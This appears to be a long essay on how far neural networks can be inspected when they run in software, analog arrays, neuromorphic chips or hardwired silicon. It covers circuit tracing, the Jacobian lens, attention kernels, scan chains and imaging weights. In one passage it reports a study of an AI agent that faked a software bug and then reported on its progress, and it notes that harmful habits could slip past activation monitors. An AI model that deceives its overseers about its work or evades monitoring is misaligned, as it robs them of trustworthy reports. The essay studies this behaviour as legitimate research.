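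A third approach leaves the weights on the analog array unchanged and trains adapters to compensate for their errors. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning test from 37.98% to 70.74%, about 15 points below the digital version's. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, put the adapters on analog devices too. These devices have a limited number of levels, so a small training step can be lost to rounding, as in the earlier example of ETANN's 6-bit weights. Li and colleagues accumulate the small steps until their total is large enough for the device to store.

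**All these results for language models come from simulated hardware.** According to Büchel and colleagues, earlier work had confirmed noise-aware training on real analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights. The simulations use realistic noise, but a real chip can also have errors that the simulations omit. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) extended noise-aware training because the amount of noise observed on real hardware changed over time, for example with temperature. According to *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026), most existing methods give little insight into when training can compensate for a device's errors.

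### Does the knowledge die with the device?

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that computers could deliberately give up the ability to copy a model exactly from one machine to another. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that different machines can run exactly the same model. An analog machine could use far less power if it learned to exploit the peculiarities of its own hardware, but its weights would then be useful only on that machine. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

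An analog network's knowledge could still be passed on by training a new device to match the old one's outputs, though Hinton expects this to be slow and painful. Thousands of digital copies of a model can share knowledge much faster by learning from different data and then averaging their weight changes. This works only if each weight has the same function in every copy.

Afroz and colleagues' chips fit Hinton's description quite well, since weights trained on one chip failed on its neighbours. The noise-aware models don't, because their weights exist as a file that an engineer can program into any number of chips whose errors stay within the expected range. The file survives if a chip breaks. So an analog network becomes mortal when its training relies on the peculiarities of one device, not simply because it is analog. Noise-aware training is designed to prevent that reliance, but it also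 gives up the advantage Hinton wanted, because the network has to tolerate the hardware's peculiarities instead of using them.

It is less clear whether mortality is a fact about the device or about what people know. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, finds both readings in Hinton's paper. In the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know. In the second, it depends on physical properties that go beyond what a standard digital computer does. The imperfect device is mortal only in the first sense. Anyone who has measured its four weights can type 0.98, −1.07, −0.95 and 1.04 into a program and reproduce it, apart from the random noise. A large array could in principle be reproduced the same way, but someone would need to measure billions of noisy, drifting cells. The metal plate is harder still to reproduce,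 because a copy would need a model of how the plate vibrates. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which develops Hinton's idea, lists as an open question how faithful such a simulation must be.

If measurement fails and only teaching is left, an inspector loses more than the engineer does. A student that learns only from the teacher's outputs could give all the right answers but have different values in its hidden units, like the rescaled network described earlier. The inspector would then have to study those units again from the start.

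## What can an inspector do with a network that runs in software?

Copying a software network's file reproduces each weight exactly, so what an inspector learns from one copy applies to every other copy. Copying is one of six operations that software makes possible, and most research on the internals of language models combines several of them.

| Operation | What it tells the inspector | What it requires of the implementation |
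|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | How strongly one unit can affect another, whatever the input | The weights exist as numbers that a program can fetch, in a known format and order |
| Record activations | Which values the units take for a particular input | Each value exists somewhere long enough for a program to copy it |
| Intervene | Whether the output depends on a particular value | A program can overwrite the value partway through a forward pass, and later steps use the new one |
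| Compute gradients | How much a small change in each weight or activation would move the output | The activations stay in memory, and every operation has a known slope |
| Copy the network | What a change does, with the original there for comparison | Someone can export all the weights exactly and load them elsewhere |
| Rerun from the same state | Whether a different output came from the inspector's change | Someone can restore everything that affected the first run |

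An inspector can read the weights without running the network. In the tiny XOR network, the weights into h1 are 1 and −1, so h1 depends on x1 minus x2 for any input. Nobody can follow billions of weights by hand like this, so most studies start with activations. If an inspector runs the tiny network on (0, 1) and records h2, she gets 1. But a network can compute a value without using it, so she has to change h2 to find out whether it matters.

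### Two experiments on the tiny network

The simplest change is ablation, which usually means setting a value to zero. Here is the tiny network with h2 held at 0:

| x1 | x2 | h2 normally | y normally | y with h2 at 0 | Answer normally | Answer with h2 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | yes | no |
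| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no | no |

Only the answer for (0, 1) changes. So the network relies on h2 alone to detect the case where x2 is on and x1 is off.

Patching means copying a value from one run into another. In the run on (1, 0), h1 is 1. If the inspector inserts that value into the run on (0, 0), the output changes from −0.5 to 0.9 × 1 + 1.1 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is the output for (1, 0). The difference between the two inputs therefore affects the output only through h1.

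Patching can also mislead by showing the output for a state that no real input can produce. Inserting h1 = 1 into the run on (0, 1) gives an output of 1.5, but no real input can switch on both hidden units, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 are never both above zero.

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the units, while ablating them one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each. For (0, 1), the slope of y with respect to h2 is 1.1, which correctly predicts that lowering h2 from 1 to 0 will lower y from 0.6 to −0.5. Gradients are less reliable for large changes. For (1, 0), every weight into h2 has a slope of zero because h2 is cut off at zero, but changing the weight from x1 into h2 from −1 to 1 would switch h2 on and raise y from 0.4 to 1.5.

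These comparisons work only if nothing else changes between runs. Rerunning the tiny network takes just the two inputs. For a language model, the inspector also has to restore the conversation so far and the random numbers that the program uses to choose each token, or the answer may differ even if she changes nothing. (Some machines also round differently from one run to the next.)

### From Dallas to Austin

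In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used several of these operations on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The team wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or whether it had memorised a similar sentence.

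Many of the model's own units respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for part of the network. The replacement has 30 million units, called "features", most of which are off at any time. A feature often stands for something recognisable, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. For a given prompt, the researchers record the active features and use a backward pass to calculate how strongly each one affects the others. They then draw the strongest effects as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

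In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and others for "capital" led to "Austin". But the graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although the team also found signs of a shortcut working alongside it.

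The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They say that even in these examples they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement also matches the original model only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller model, excluding prompts where the original was very confident, and found that the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by switching features off.

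The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, because the method holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for its correct answer traced "B" back to features that respond to the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step takes place in attention.

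### From spider to ant

The July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used gradients differently, to study newer Claude models. It examined whether a model has a small set of internal representations, separate from the rest of its processing, that it can put into words and use for reasoning.

For each layer, they computed how a small change in its activations would change the activations in the final layer. They averaged these slopes over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. To read a recorded activation h, they calculate

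word scores = output step(J × h)

where the output step is the one the model normally uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The highest scores belong to words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. It replaces all the later layers with their average slopes, much as someone could replace everything after h1 in the tiny network with the number 0.9.

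Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the part of the activations that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer became "6". Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

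Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" instead already contained part of the answer "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A concept sometimes appeared in the activations when the model was not using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Asked for the language of the passage, the model now answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, so an inspector who only recorded activations could not have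 told which tasks used it. The same pattern held across eight passages.

The study also shows why it helps to have a copy of the original network. The researchers trained a version of Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection when someone interrupted its work and asked for one. They tested both versions, without interruption, on transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, the original scored 0.25 and the trained version 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also appeared in the lens more often after training. Removing 176 related patterns from the activations raised the trained version's score to 0.22 but left the original at 0.25. Without the original, the researchers could not have ruled out that removing these patterns makes any model less honest.

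The lens can only show single tokens, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and some readouts make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers recommend the lens for flagging conversations for review because it takes little computation, but they don't claim it is enough to monitor a model's alignment. They point out that a harmful habit could become as automatic as continuing a Spanish passage and bypass the part of the activations that the lens can read.

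Other people have begun to use these methods on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs of such models. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the lens, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Values that never reach memory

Running in software doesn't guarantee that a model can be inspected. Companies serve language models with programs designed for speed. One popular serving program, vLLM, by itself offers no way to read or change a model's activations or attention, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes a plug-in for it.

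Some intermediate values never reach the GPU's main memory. Reading and writing that memory is slow, so programmers merge several operations into one and keep the values in between on the chip. A merged version of the tiny network could compute y in one operation and overwrite h1 right after using it.

Attention is the most important case. A transformer computes a score for every pair of tokens and turns the scores into shares that set how much each token draws on the earlier ones. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes the usual method, which writes the full grid of scores to main memory, reads it back to compute the shares, and writes the shares out too. The paper introduced a method that gets the same result without storing either grid.

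Suppose a token attends to three earlier ones, whose scores correspond to weights of 1, 3 and 4 and whose values are 10, 20 and 30. The shares are 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, and the result is 10/8 + 60/8 + 120/8 = 23.75. FlashAttention instead keeps two running totals:

| After token | Total weight | Total of weight × value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 |
| 3 | 8 | 190 |

At the end it divides 190 by 8 and gets 23.75. It never computes the first token's share of 1/8. While it is processing that token, it doesn't yet know that the total will be 8, and by the time it does, it has discarded the 1. (The real method works on blocks of tokens and rescales the totals to keep the numbers manageable.)

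This greatly reduces data movement. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 sets of attention shares. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, storing every share at 16 bits would take about 33 GB, twice as much as the model's weights. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard attention code. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that methods of this kind are the default in vLLM and in SGLang, another serving program. An inspector often needs the attention shares, as in the question about World War II, but these programs don't keep them by default.

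### What it costs to get them back

A researcher can run the model with slower code that keeps every intermediate value. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight, a tool that lets her read and set activations, compute gradients and edit weights in any network written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework. In the paper's example, three lines of code set three units in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", which changes its next word from "truth" to "lie".

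On a computer with four H100 GPUs, patching this model for 32 prompts took NNsight about a third of a second, about the same as three other research tools. If a model is too large for a laboratory's own computers, the researcher can send the experiment to NDIF, a shared service that keeps models loaded and returns only the results she asks for. Communication adds a roughly constant delay, but in tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, patching was faster through NDIF for models with 3 billion weights or more.

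That is fast enough for research, but Blum and colleagues say NNsight and a similar tool, TransformerLens, are too slow for serving customers. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that earlier tools have mostly not worked for realistic use of models above 10 billion weights, which run across several GPUs. Inspection during ordinary use still has practical value. According to Blum and colleagues, Google has added probes to its public Gemini model that check its activations for misuse.

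Blum and colleagues therefore built a version of FlashAttention that also saves the larger attention shares. Suppose it must save every share of at least 0.3 in the example above. As it processes each token, it saves the weight if it is at least 0.3 of the total so far. It saves all three weights, which are 1 out of 1, 3 out of 4 and 4 out of 8. Once it knows the final total, it discards the first, whose share is only 0.125. The total can only grow, so this method never misses a share that is large enough at the end. They report negligible slowdown, up to a hundred times less than with existing tools.

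*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies activations to a separate area of GPU memory and sends them to the main computer later. Yu, Xiong and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for large batches of work and about 6% for live use. Like Blum and colleagues, they were testing their own tool. If the GPU produces recorded values faster than the connection to the main computer can carry them, the operator must slow the model down or lose some of the data.

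Recording activations can slightly change a model's output. When Yu and colleagues recorded most kinds of activation in a small model, its output stayed identical to the last bit, but recording the queries and keys used in attention changed it at 16-bit precision. The merged code had kept these numbers more precisely between steps, and storing them for the inspector rounded them. The difference disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

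### When the owner withholds access

All these obstacles come from how people wrote the programs, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can rewrite them. A customer of a commercial model can't, because the company keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial services don't provide activations or gradients. Their tool doesn't help with closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and NDIF gives users access only to models whose providers have authorised them.

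The owner of a closed model can still perform all six operations. Anthropic's circuit-tracing team worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so outsiders can repeat the method on open models but can't check what the team found in Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could technically offer experiments like theirs while keeping the weights secret. The company would run an outsider's experiment on its own machines and return only the results. They also warn that access to a model's internals could help people find and exploit its weaknesses, which gives owners a reason to be cautious besides commercial secrecy.

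Having a network's weights isn't always enough to study it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the insides of neural networks. Of those from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, although much better open models were available. They suspect this is partly because large models are expensive and difficult to run.

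### Is seeing every number the same as understanding?

A sceptic could still object that a complete record of a network's numbers doesn't explain what the network does. Even after Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important parts, an attribution graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Jonas and Kording struggled to understand the microprocessor even though they worked on a simulated chip and could record every transistor.

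The objection is correct, and the success rate of about a quarter supports it, but access lets an inspector find out when an explanation is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their groups of features before they measured the effect of suppressing them, so the explanation with Texas as a middle step could have failed its test. The Jacobian lens did fail on 30% of the two-step prompts in Sonnet 4.5, and nobody would have known this without being able to intervene. Someone who sees only the model's answers can invent the same explanations but has fewer ways to test them.

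This reply works better for single steps than for whole models. The California swap shows that one intermediate step matters for one prompt, but it can't rule out a mechanism nobody thought to look for. An owner could repeat all six operations indefinitely and still not prove by either method that a model would never deceive its users.

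## What can be read out of a network built in hardware?

The operator of the Mark I Perceptron could learn more about the machine than its answers. Each response unit gives only 0 or 1, but the total voltage behind that answer can take any value in a range. As Hay and colleagues point out in the manual of 1960, those totals contain more information about the results of training than a count of 0s and 1s. To read them, the operator plugged in a separate voltmeter and turned a switch to one of the eight response units. A second switch chose between two readings:

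reading 1 = total value of the connected association units that are on ÷ number of connected units

reading 2 = total value of all connected association units ÷ number of connected units

Neither reading gives a single weight, because the wiring adds the units' voltages together before they reach the meter. The operator can't connect just one unit, since the machine connects the association units in groups of eight, the number on one circuit card.

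She can still work out a single weight by taking two readings and subtracting. To keep the numbers small, suppose only four units feed a response unit, with values of 3, −1, 2 and −4. Reading 2 is 0, because the four values add up to 0. Lamps on the circuit cards show which units are on, so she looks for two pictures that differ by one unit:

| Picture | Units that are on | Their total | Reading 1 |
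|---|---|---|---|
| A | First, second and third | 4 | 1 |
| B | First and second | 2 | 0.5 |

The readings differ by 0.5. Multiplying by the number of connected units gives 2, the value of the third unit.

Finding two such pictures takes some patience, but an inspector can set the input by hand with the Mark I's 400 switches. The pictures don't have to differ by exactly one unit. Four pictures that switch on sufficiently different groups of units give four equations for the four unknown values. The method can still fail, for example if the first two units always switch on together. Values of 3 and −1 for those units would then give the same readings as 1 and 1, and the machine would give the same answers.

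Large groups are harder to measure. A unit's value ranges from −11 to +11 volts, but if all 512 units feed one response unit, moving one of them across that whole range changes the reading by only 43 millivolts.

The operator could also use switches to force any input or response unit on or off. Hay and colleagues describe no such switches for the association units, so she could watch this hidden layer but had no direct way to set it.

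### A chip that came with measuring equipment

Intel's analog ETANN chip gave its users much better access. *Training System for Neural Networks and the Like* (Brooks, Cossitt and colleagues, 1993), a patent filed in 1990, describes the adapter that connected the chip to a PC. The adapter could measure the charge in a single memory cell, the current through a single synapse, and a neuron's weighted sum before the S-shaped curve was applied. It could also draw current away from a neuron's summing point to change the sum. An inspector with this adapter could read weights, record activations and intervene, three of the six operations that software allows.

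The adapter finds a cell's charge by searching for the voltage at which the cell switches on. It distinguishes 4,096 levels (12 bits), and each test halves the range that remains, so 12 tests are enough. Raising the voltage one level at a time could take more than 4,000 tests. For 10,240 cells, this search needs about 123,000 tests instead of up to 42 million. The weights themselves are less precise than the adapter's 12-bit resolution.

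A single high-precision converter turns the 64 neuron outputs into numbers one at a time. This works because the outputs stay steady until the adapter has read them all. But the musical instrument that Thorson and colleagues built from the same chip fed its outputs back into its inputs and oscillated, so reading the outputs one after another would have measured each neuron at a different moment in the sound.

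Intel provided all this access because training required it. To change a weight, the system reads its present value, calculates the difference from the desired value, and applies a voltage pulse whose height and width depend on that difference. An engineer who has to set analog weights therefore needs a way to measure them. A factory that prints weights from a photomask has no such need, so the most accurate hardware copies of a network may come with the least access.

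Measuring an analog circuit can also change it. Suppose the point carrying h1 in the tiny XOR network has a voltage of 0.1 and supplies it through a resistance of 1 million ohms. A meter with a resistance of 10 million ohms draws a little current and pulls the voltage down to 0.091. The reading is about 9% too low, and the next layer also receives the lower voltage, so the network's output for (1, 0) falls from 0.4 to 0.32. A designer can prevent most of this drop with a buffer, an amplifier that copies a voltage while drawing almost no current. But every buffer uses space and power, so she has to choose which points to buffer.

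### Recording from neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips have units that imitate nerve cells by sending each other brief pulses. Their main users are researchers, so designers expect them to want recordings of the units' activity, but recording more units still means recording each in less detail.

BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neurons. One fast converter can follow the voltage of one or two of them, taking roughly 30 million samples a second. A bank of slower converters reads all the neurons in parallel. In "Surrogate Gradients for Analog Neuromorphic Computing" (2022), Cramer and colleagues used the slower bank for chip-in-the-loop training, because their backward pass needed the voltages of the hidden neurons. As with ETANN, the access an inspector would want exists because training needs it.

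Intel's Loihi 2 chip is digital and holds up to a million neurons in 128 cores. The cores start a new time step only when all of them have finished the last one, and small ordinary processors on the same chip can read the neurons' values between steps. Reading the values this way doesn't disturb them, but it delays the whole network.

SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, runs neurons as programs on 152 small Arm processors per chip. It is therefore a software implementation, and a programmer can record any variable as long as there is memory to hold the data. Each processor has 128 kilobytes of its own. Saving a 2-byte voltage for each of 250 neurons at every step would fill that memory in about 260 steps, even if it held no program or weights. The programmer would then have to send the data elsewhere or record fewer neurons.

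### Getting values out of a digital chip

A commercial digital chip has far more internal values than pins. Engineers call a value observable if someone outside the chip can determine it, and controllable if they can set it. Both depend on paths that the designer has to include before manufacture.

Factories also need some of these paths to find defective chips. They usually use a scan chain. Digital circuits keep values between clock ticks in small stores called registers. Each register normally takes its next value from the circuit around it, but in test mode it takes the value of the register next to it, so the contents move along the chain and leave through a pin, one bit per tick. New bits can enter at the other end at the same time.

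A scan chain lets a tester record and patch activations even on a chip whose weights can't be changed. The hardwired digital version of the tiny network, for example, computes 9·h1 + 11·h2 − 5. Suppose that h1 and h2 each have a one-bit register in the same scan chain. For the input (1, 1), both hidden values are 0 and the output is −5, a "no". A tester stops the clock after the hidden layer, switches to test mode and lets two ticks pass. As the two 0s come out, she feeds in a 1 for h1 and a 0 for h2, which changes only h1. When she restarts the chip, the output is 4, a "yes".

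The scan chain doesn't reach values that exist only on the wires between registers, such as the product 9·h1. This matters little in a digital chip, because anyone who knows the weight and has read h1 can calculate the product.

Speed is a bigger problem. Reading out a single chain of a million registers at 50 million bits a second takes 20 milliseconds. At 17,000 tokens a second, Taalas's HC1 would generate 340 tokens in that time. Designers can use many shorter chains in parallel, but scanning still interrupts the chip's work, so it suits occasional snapshots better than continuous monitoring.

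Manufacturers also have a reason to close these paths. In 2004, Bo Yang, Kaijie Wu and Ramesh Karri showed that an attacker could use a scan chain to extract the secret key from an encryption chip. Companies often disable test access or protect it with a password before they sell a chip. An inspector may therefore be unable to use any of the paths she needs, even if the chip has them all. The manufacturer could lift this limit, unlike the noise in an analog cell.

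### What would it take to read HC1?

Taalas has offered public access to HC1 through a chatbot and an API. According to Bajic's announcement, customers can adjust the size of the context window and add low-rank adapters. Bajic doesn't mention access to activations, but the chip may still allow it, since Taalas must have some way of testing its chips.

If Taalas did want to provide activations, could the chip send them out fast enough? Llama 3.1 8B passes a list of 4,096 numbers from each of its 32 layers to the next. This list is what many inspection methods read, including the Jacobian lens. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, the traffic is

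4,096 × 2 bytes × 32 layers × 17,000 tokens a second ≈ 4.5 GB a second

HC1 is on a card that plugs into a server's PCI-Express slot. Taalas hasn't said which version of the standard the card uses or how many lanes, but a 16-lane slot of the 2017 version carries about 32 GB a second in each direction. The Next Platform reports that HC1 puts little load on the connection. The next table compares the layer outputs with other data an inspector might want. The "inner units" in the table are the 14,336 units in the middle of each layer's feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that handles each token separately.

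| What the chip sends out | Numbers per token | Traffic at 17,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score per layer | 32 | 0.001 GB a second |
| The output of every layer | 131,072 | 4.5 GB a second |
| All the inner units | 458,752 | 15.6 GB a second |
| All attention shares, with 2,000 tokens of context | 2,048,000 | 69.6 GB a second |

Only the attention shares would clearly overload such a connection. If the chip's designers allow it to pause, an inspector could still read the shares by running it at a tenth of its speed. For a single user, that would be faster than most GPUs.

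Storage would become a problem sooner. Keeping every layer output from one card would take about 385 terabytes a day, and The Next Platform describes a server with ten cards. An operator would have to save only a sample of the outputs, or have the chip calculate a few scores from them and discard the outputs themselves. A probe is small enough to run on the chip. It multiplies a layer's 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights of its own and adds up the products, so the chip sends only one number per layer.

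If an inspector can't read HC1's activations, the likely obstacle is a lack of taps rather than bandwidth. A tap here means a path from the circuits that hold a layer's output to the edge of the chip. The output already exists as bits because it has to travel to the next layer, and copying it should be much easier than computing it. But Taalas would have to plan the taps before manufacture. Changing the two metal layers that it customizes for each new model might not be enough to add them afterwards. That depends on the chip's layout, which nobody outside the company has seen.

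AMD may still have time to include them, since, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, the company hasn't disclosed which future accelerators will contain Taalas's technology.

Until then, adapters might let an inspector read some activations indirectly. Suppose the tiny network is hardwired and its owner can add an adapter that computes 0.1·h1 and adds it to y. For the input (1, 0), y is 0.4 without the adapter and 0.5 with it. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives h1 = 1, without any tap on the hidden layer. The Mark I's operator used the same subtraction.

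This would be much harder on a language model. An adapter in an early layer changes what every later layer computes, so the difference in the output no longer depends on only one activation. The inspector would also need the model's scores for each possible token, because a small change in them often doesn't change the text. Bajic doesn't say whether the service returns scores, or how customers would load adapters they designed themselves. The method is best tried on an open model first.

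### Photographing the weights

A mask ROM stores its data in the chip's physical structure, so someone with a good enough microscope can read it without the manufacturer's help. *Two dies in one package* (2021) shows a close-up of an old ROM with individual bits visible. Each 1 looks like an oval bubble, where the insulating layer is thin and the metal above lies close enough to the silicon to form a transistor. Everywhere else the insulation is too thick for the metal to have any effect.

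Turning the picture into data takes more work. In an example from FPGA Arcade, every column of a small ROM crosses 12 lines, and the reader writes a 1 where there is a transistor and a 0 where there isn't, producing strings such as 100110100100. Each string describes a circuit, so the reader also has to work out how the chip selects the lines and combines them. In another ROM on the same site, the contents are in six tables that share a set of output wires, and the reader has to discover this before the bits make sense.

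Reading out HC1 would take far more work. It has 53 billion transistors in 815 square millimetres, an average of one per square about 124 nanometres on a side. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details much smaller than 200 nanometres, so the work would need an electron microscope or something similar. The weights are in two metal layers, and a laboratory would have to remove any layers above them to expose them, which would destroy the chip.

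At one pixel per 10 nanometres, an image of one whole layer contains about 8 trillion pixels. A microscope that captured 10 million pixels a second would take a little over nine days to record it. The inspector would then have to read the image almost perfectly, because an error rate of one in a million would still leave 8,000 of the 8 billion weights wrong.

Even a perfect picture of the chip shows connections rather than numbers. Taalas hasn't published how the connections encode weights, but the original weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public. An investigator could work out the encoding by comparing those weights with the pattern on the chip, allowing for the rounding to 3 and 6 bits. If Taalas used the same encoding for a second model, she could read that model's weights even if they were secret.

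The weights in the design by Liu and colleagues could be read the same way, because each weight is a wire that ends in one of 16 regions. A picture of ETANN's structure would not show its weights, because they are stored as amounts of electric charge and every cell looks alike. Researchers have also recovered the weights of small networks from the electromagnetic signals that a device gives off while it runs.

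Photographs show only the weights. The activations of a particular run are gone by the time anyone opens the chip, so the investigator has to recreate them by running a network with the weights she found.

### Every transistor on record

The Visual 6502 project, run by a group of enthusiasts, photographed the MOS 6502 and used the pictures to build a simulation of its transistors and wires. The 6502 is an ordinary microprocessor from 1975 that was used in early home computers. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the simulation for an experiment in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017). They treated the chip as a brain and three Atari games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours. Engineers already know how the 6502 works, so Jonas and Kording could compare the results of neuroscience methods with the right answer.

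"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip in turn and checking which of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed belong to general circuits, such as those for addition, that the game used in a way the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found a similar result in a brain might mistake such parts for ones dedicated to that game.

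Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain sight. Some transistors matched closely, although representing brightness isn't their function. Averaging activity over whole regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these weren't informative either. A method that searches for patterns shared by many transistors did a little better, because some of the patterns corresponded to the clock and to the signal that separates reading from writing. None of the analyses recovered how the processor is organised, from transistors to logic gates to larger units such as the adder.

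A microprocessor may be a poor stand-in for a brain, because it has a central clock and only a few kinds of parts, and it stops working if one important part fails. Jonas and Kording accept that the two differ a great deal. But they argue that methods that work on brains should have got further on the chip, because it is much simpler and they had complete data, which no neuroscientist has.

I find another objection more serious for neural networks. *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* run on the same transistors and differ in the program in memory, so a tester who removes a transistor damages the machine and learns little about the game. The tiny network would have the same problem on an ordinary processor. Both hidden units use the same circuit to compare a number with zero, so breaking it would disrupt h1 and h2 together. In the hardwired version, a tester could cut the wires that carry h2 to the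 output. Only the answer for (0, 1) would change, which matches the result of ablating h2 in software.

Lesion tests should therefore work better on a hardwired network than they did on the 6502, as long as each unit has its own circuits. If a designer saves space by having many units use the same adder in turn, damage to that adder affects all of them, and the results are hard to interpret, as they were for the 6502.

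In "What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?" (2019), Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They think such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through the tuning of their units. A photographed chip contains the weights but none of the training code, so an investigator who had only the chip would lack the part they consider easier to understand.

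## Does the same network behave the same on different hardware?

An inspector who can't read activations out of a chip can run the same weights on a GPU and study that copy instead. Her findings are useful only if the chip behaves like the copy. Identical weights don't guarantee this, since even two GPUs that load the same file can produce different outputs for the same prompt.

### Why the order of addition matters

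Language models mostly run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits wherever the decimal point falls. The machine rounds after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and must add 10.0 and four values of 0.04. The exact sum is 10.16.

| Order | What happens | Result |
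|---|---|---|
| Largest number first | 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, four times in a row | 10.0 |
| In two groups | 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 gives 10.0, the other two give 0.08, and 10.08 rounds up | 10.1 |
| Small numbers first | The four small numbers add up to 0.16, and 10.16 rounds up | 10.2 |

If this sum is the score of one possible next token and another token scores 10.1, the network outputs the other token with the first order of addition but not with the last. The two answers then differ at that token and can differ in everything after it.

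In real number formats, the order of addition can also change the total, though by less. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so just above 1 its numbers are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes second, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result.

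### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues against a common explanation for why a language model's answers vary on a GPU, which is that the GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same bits every time.

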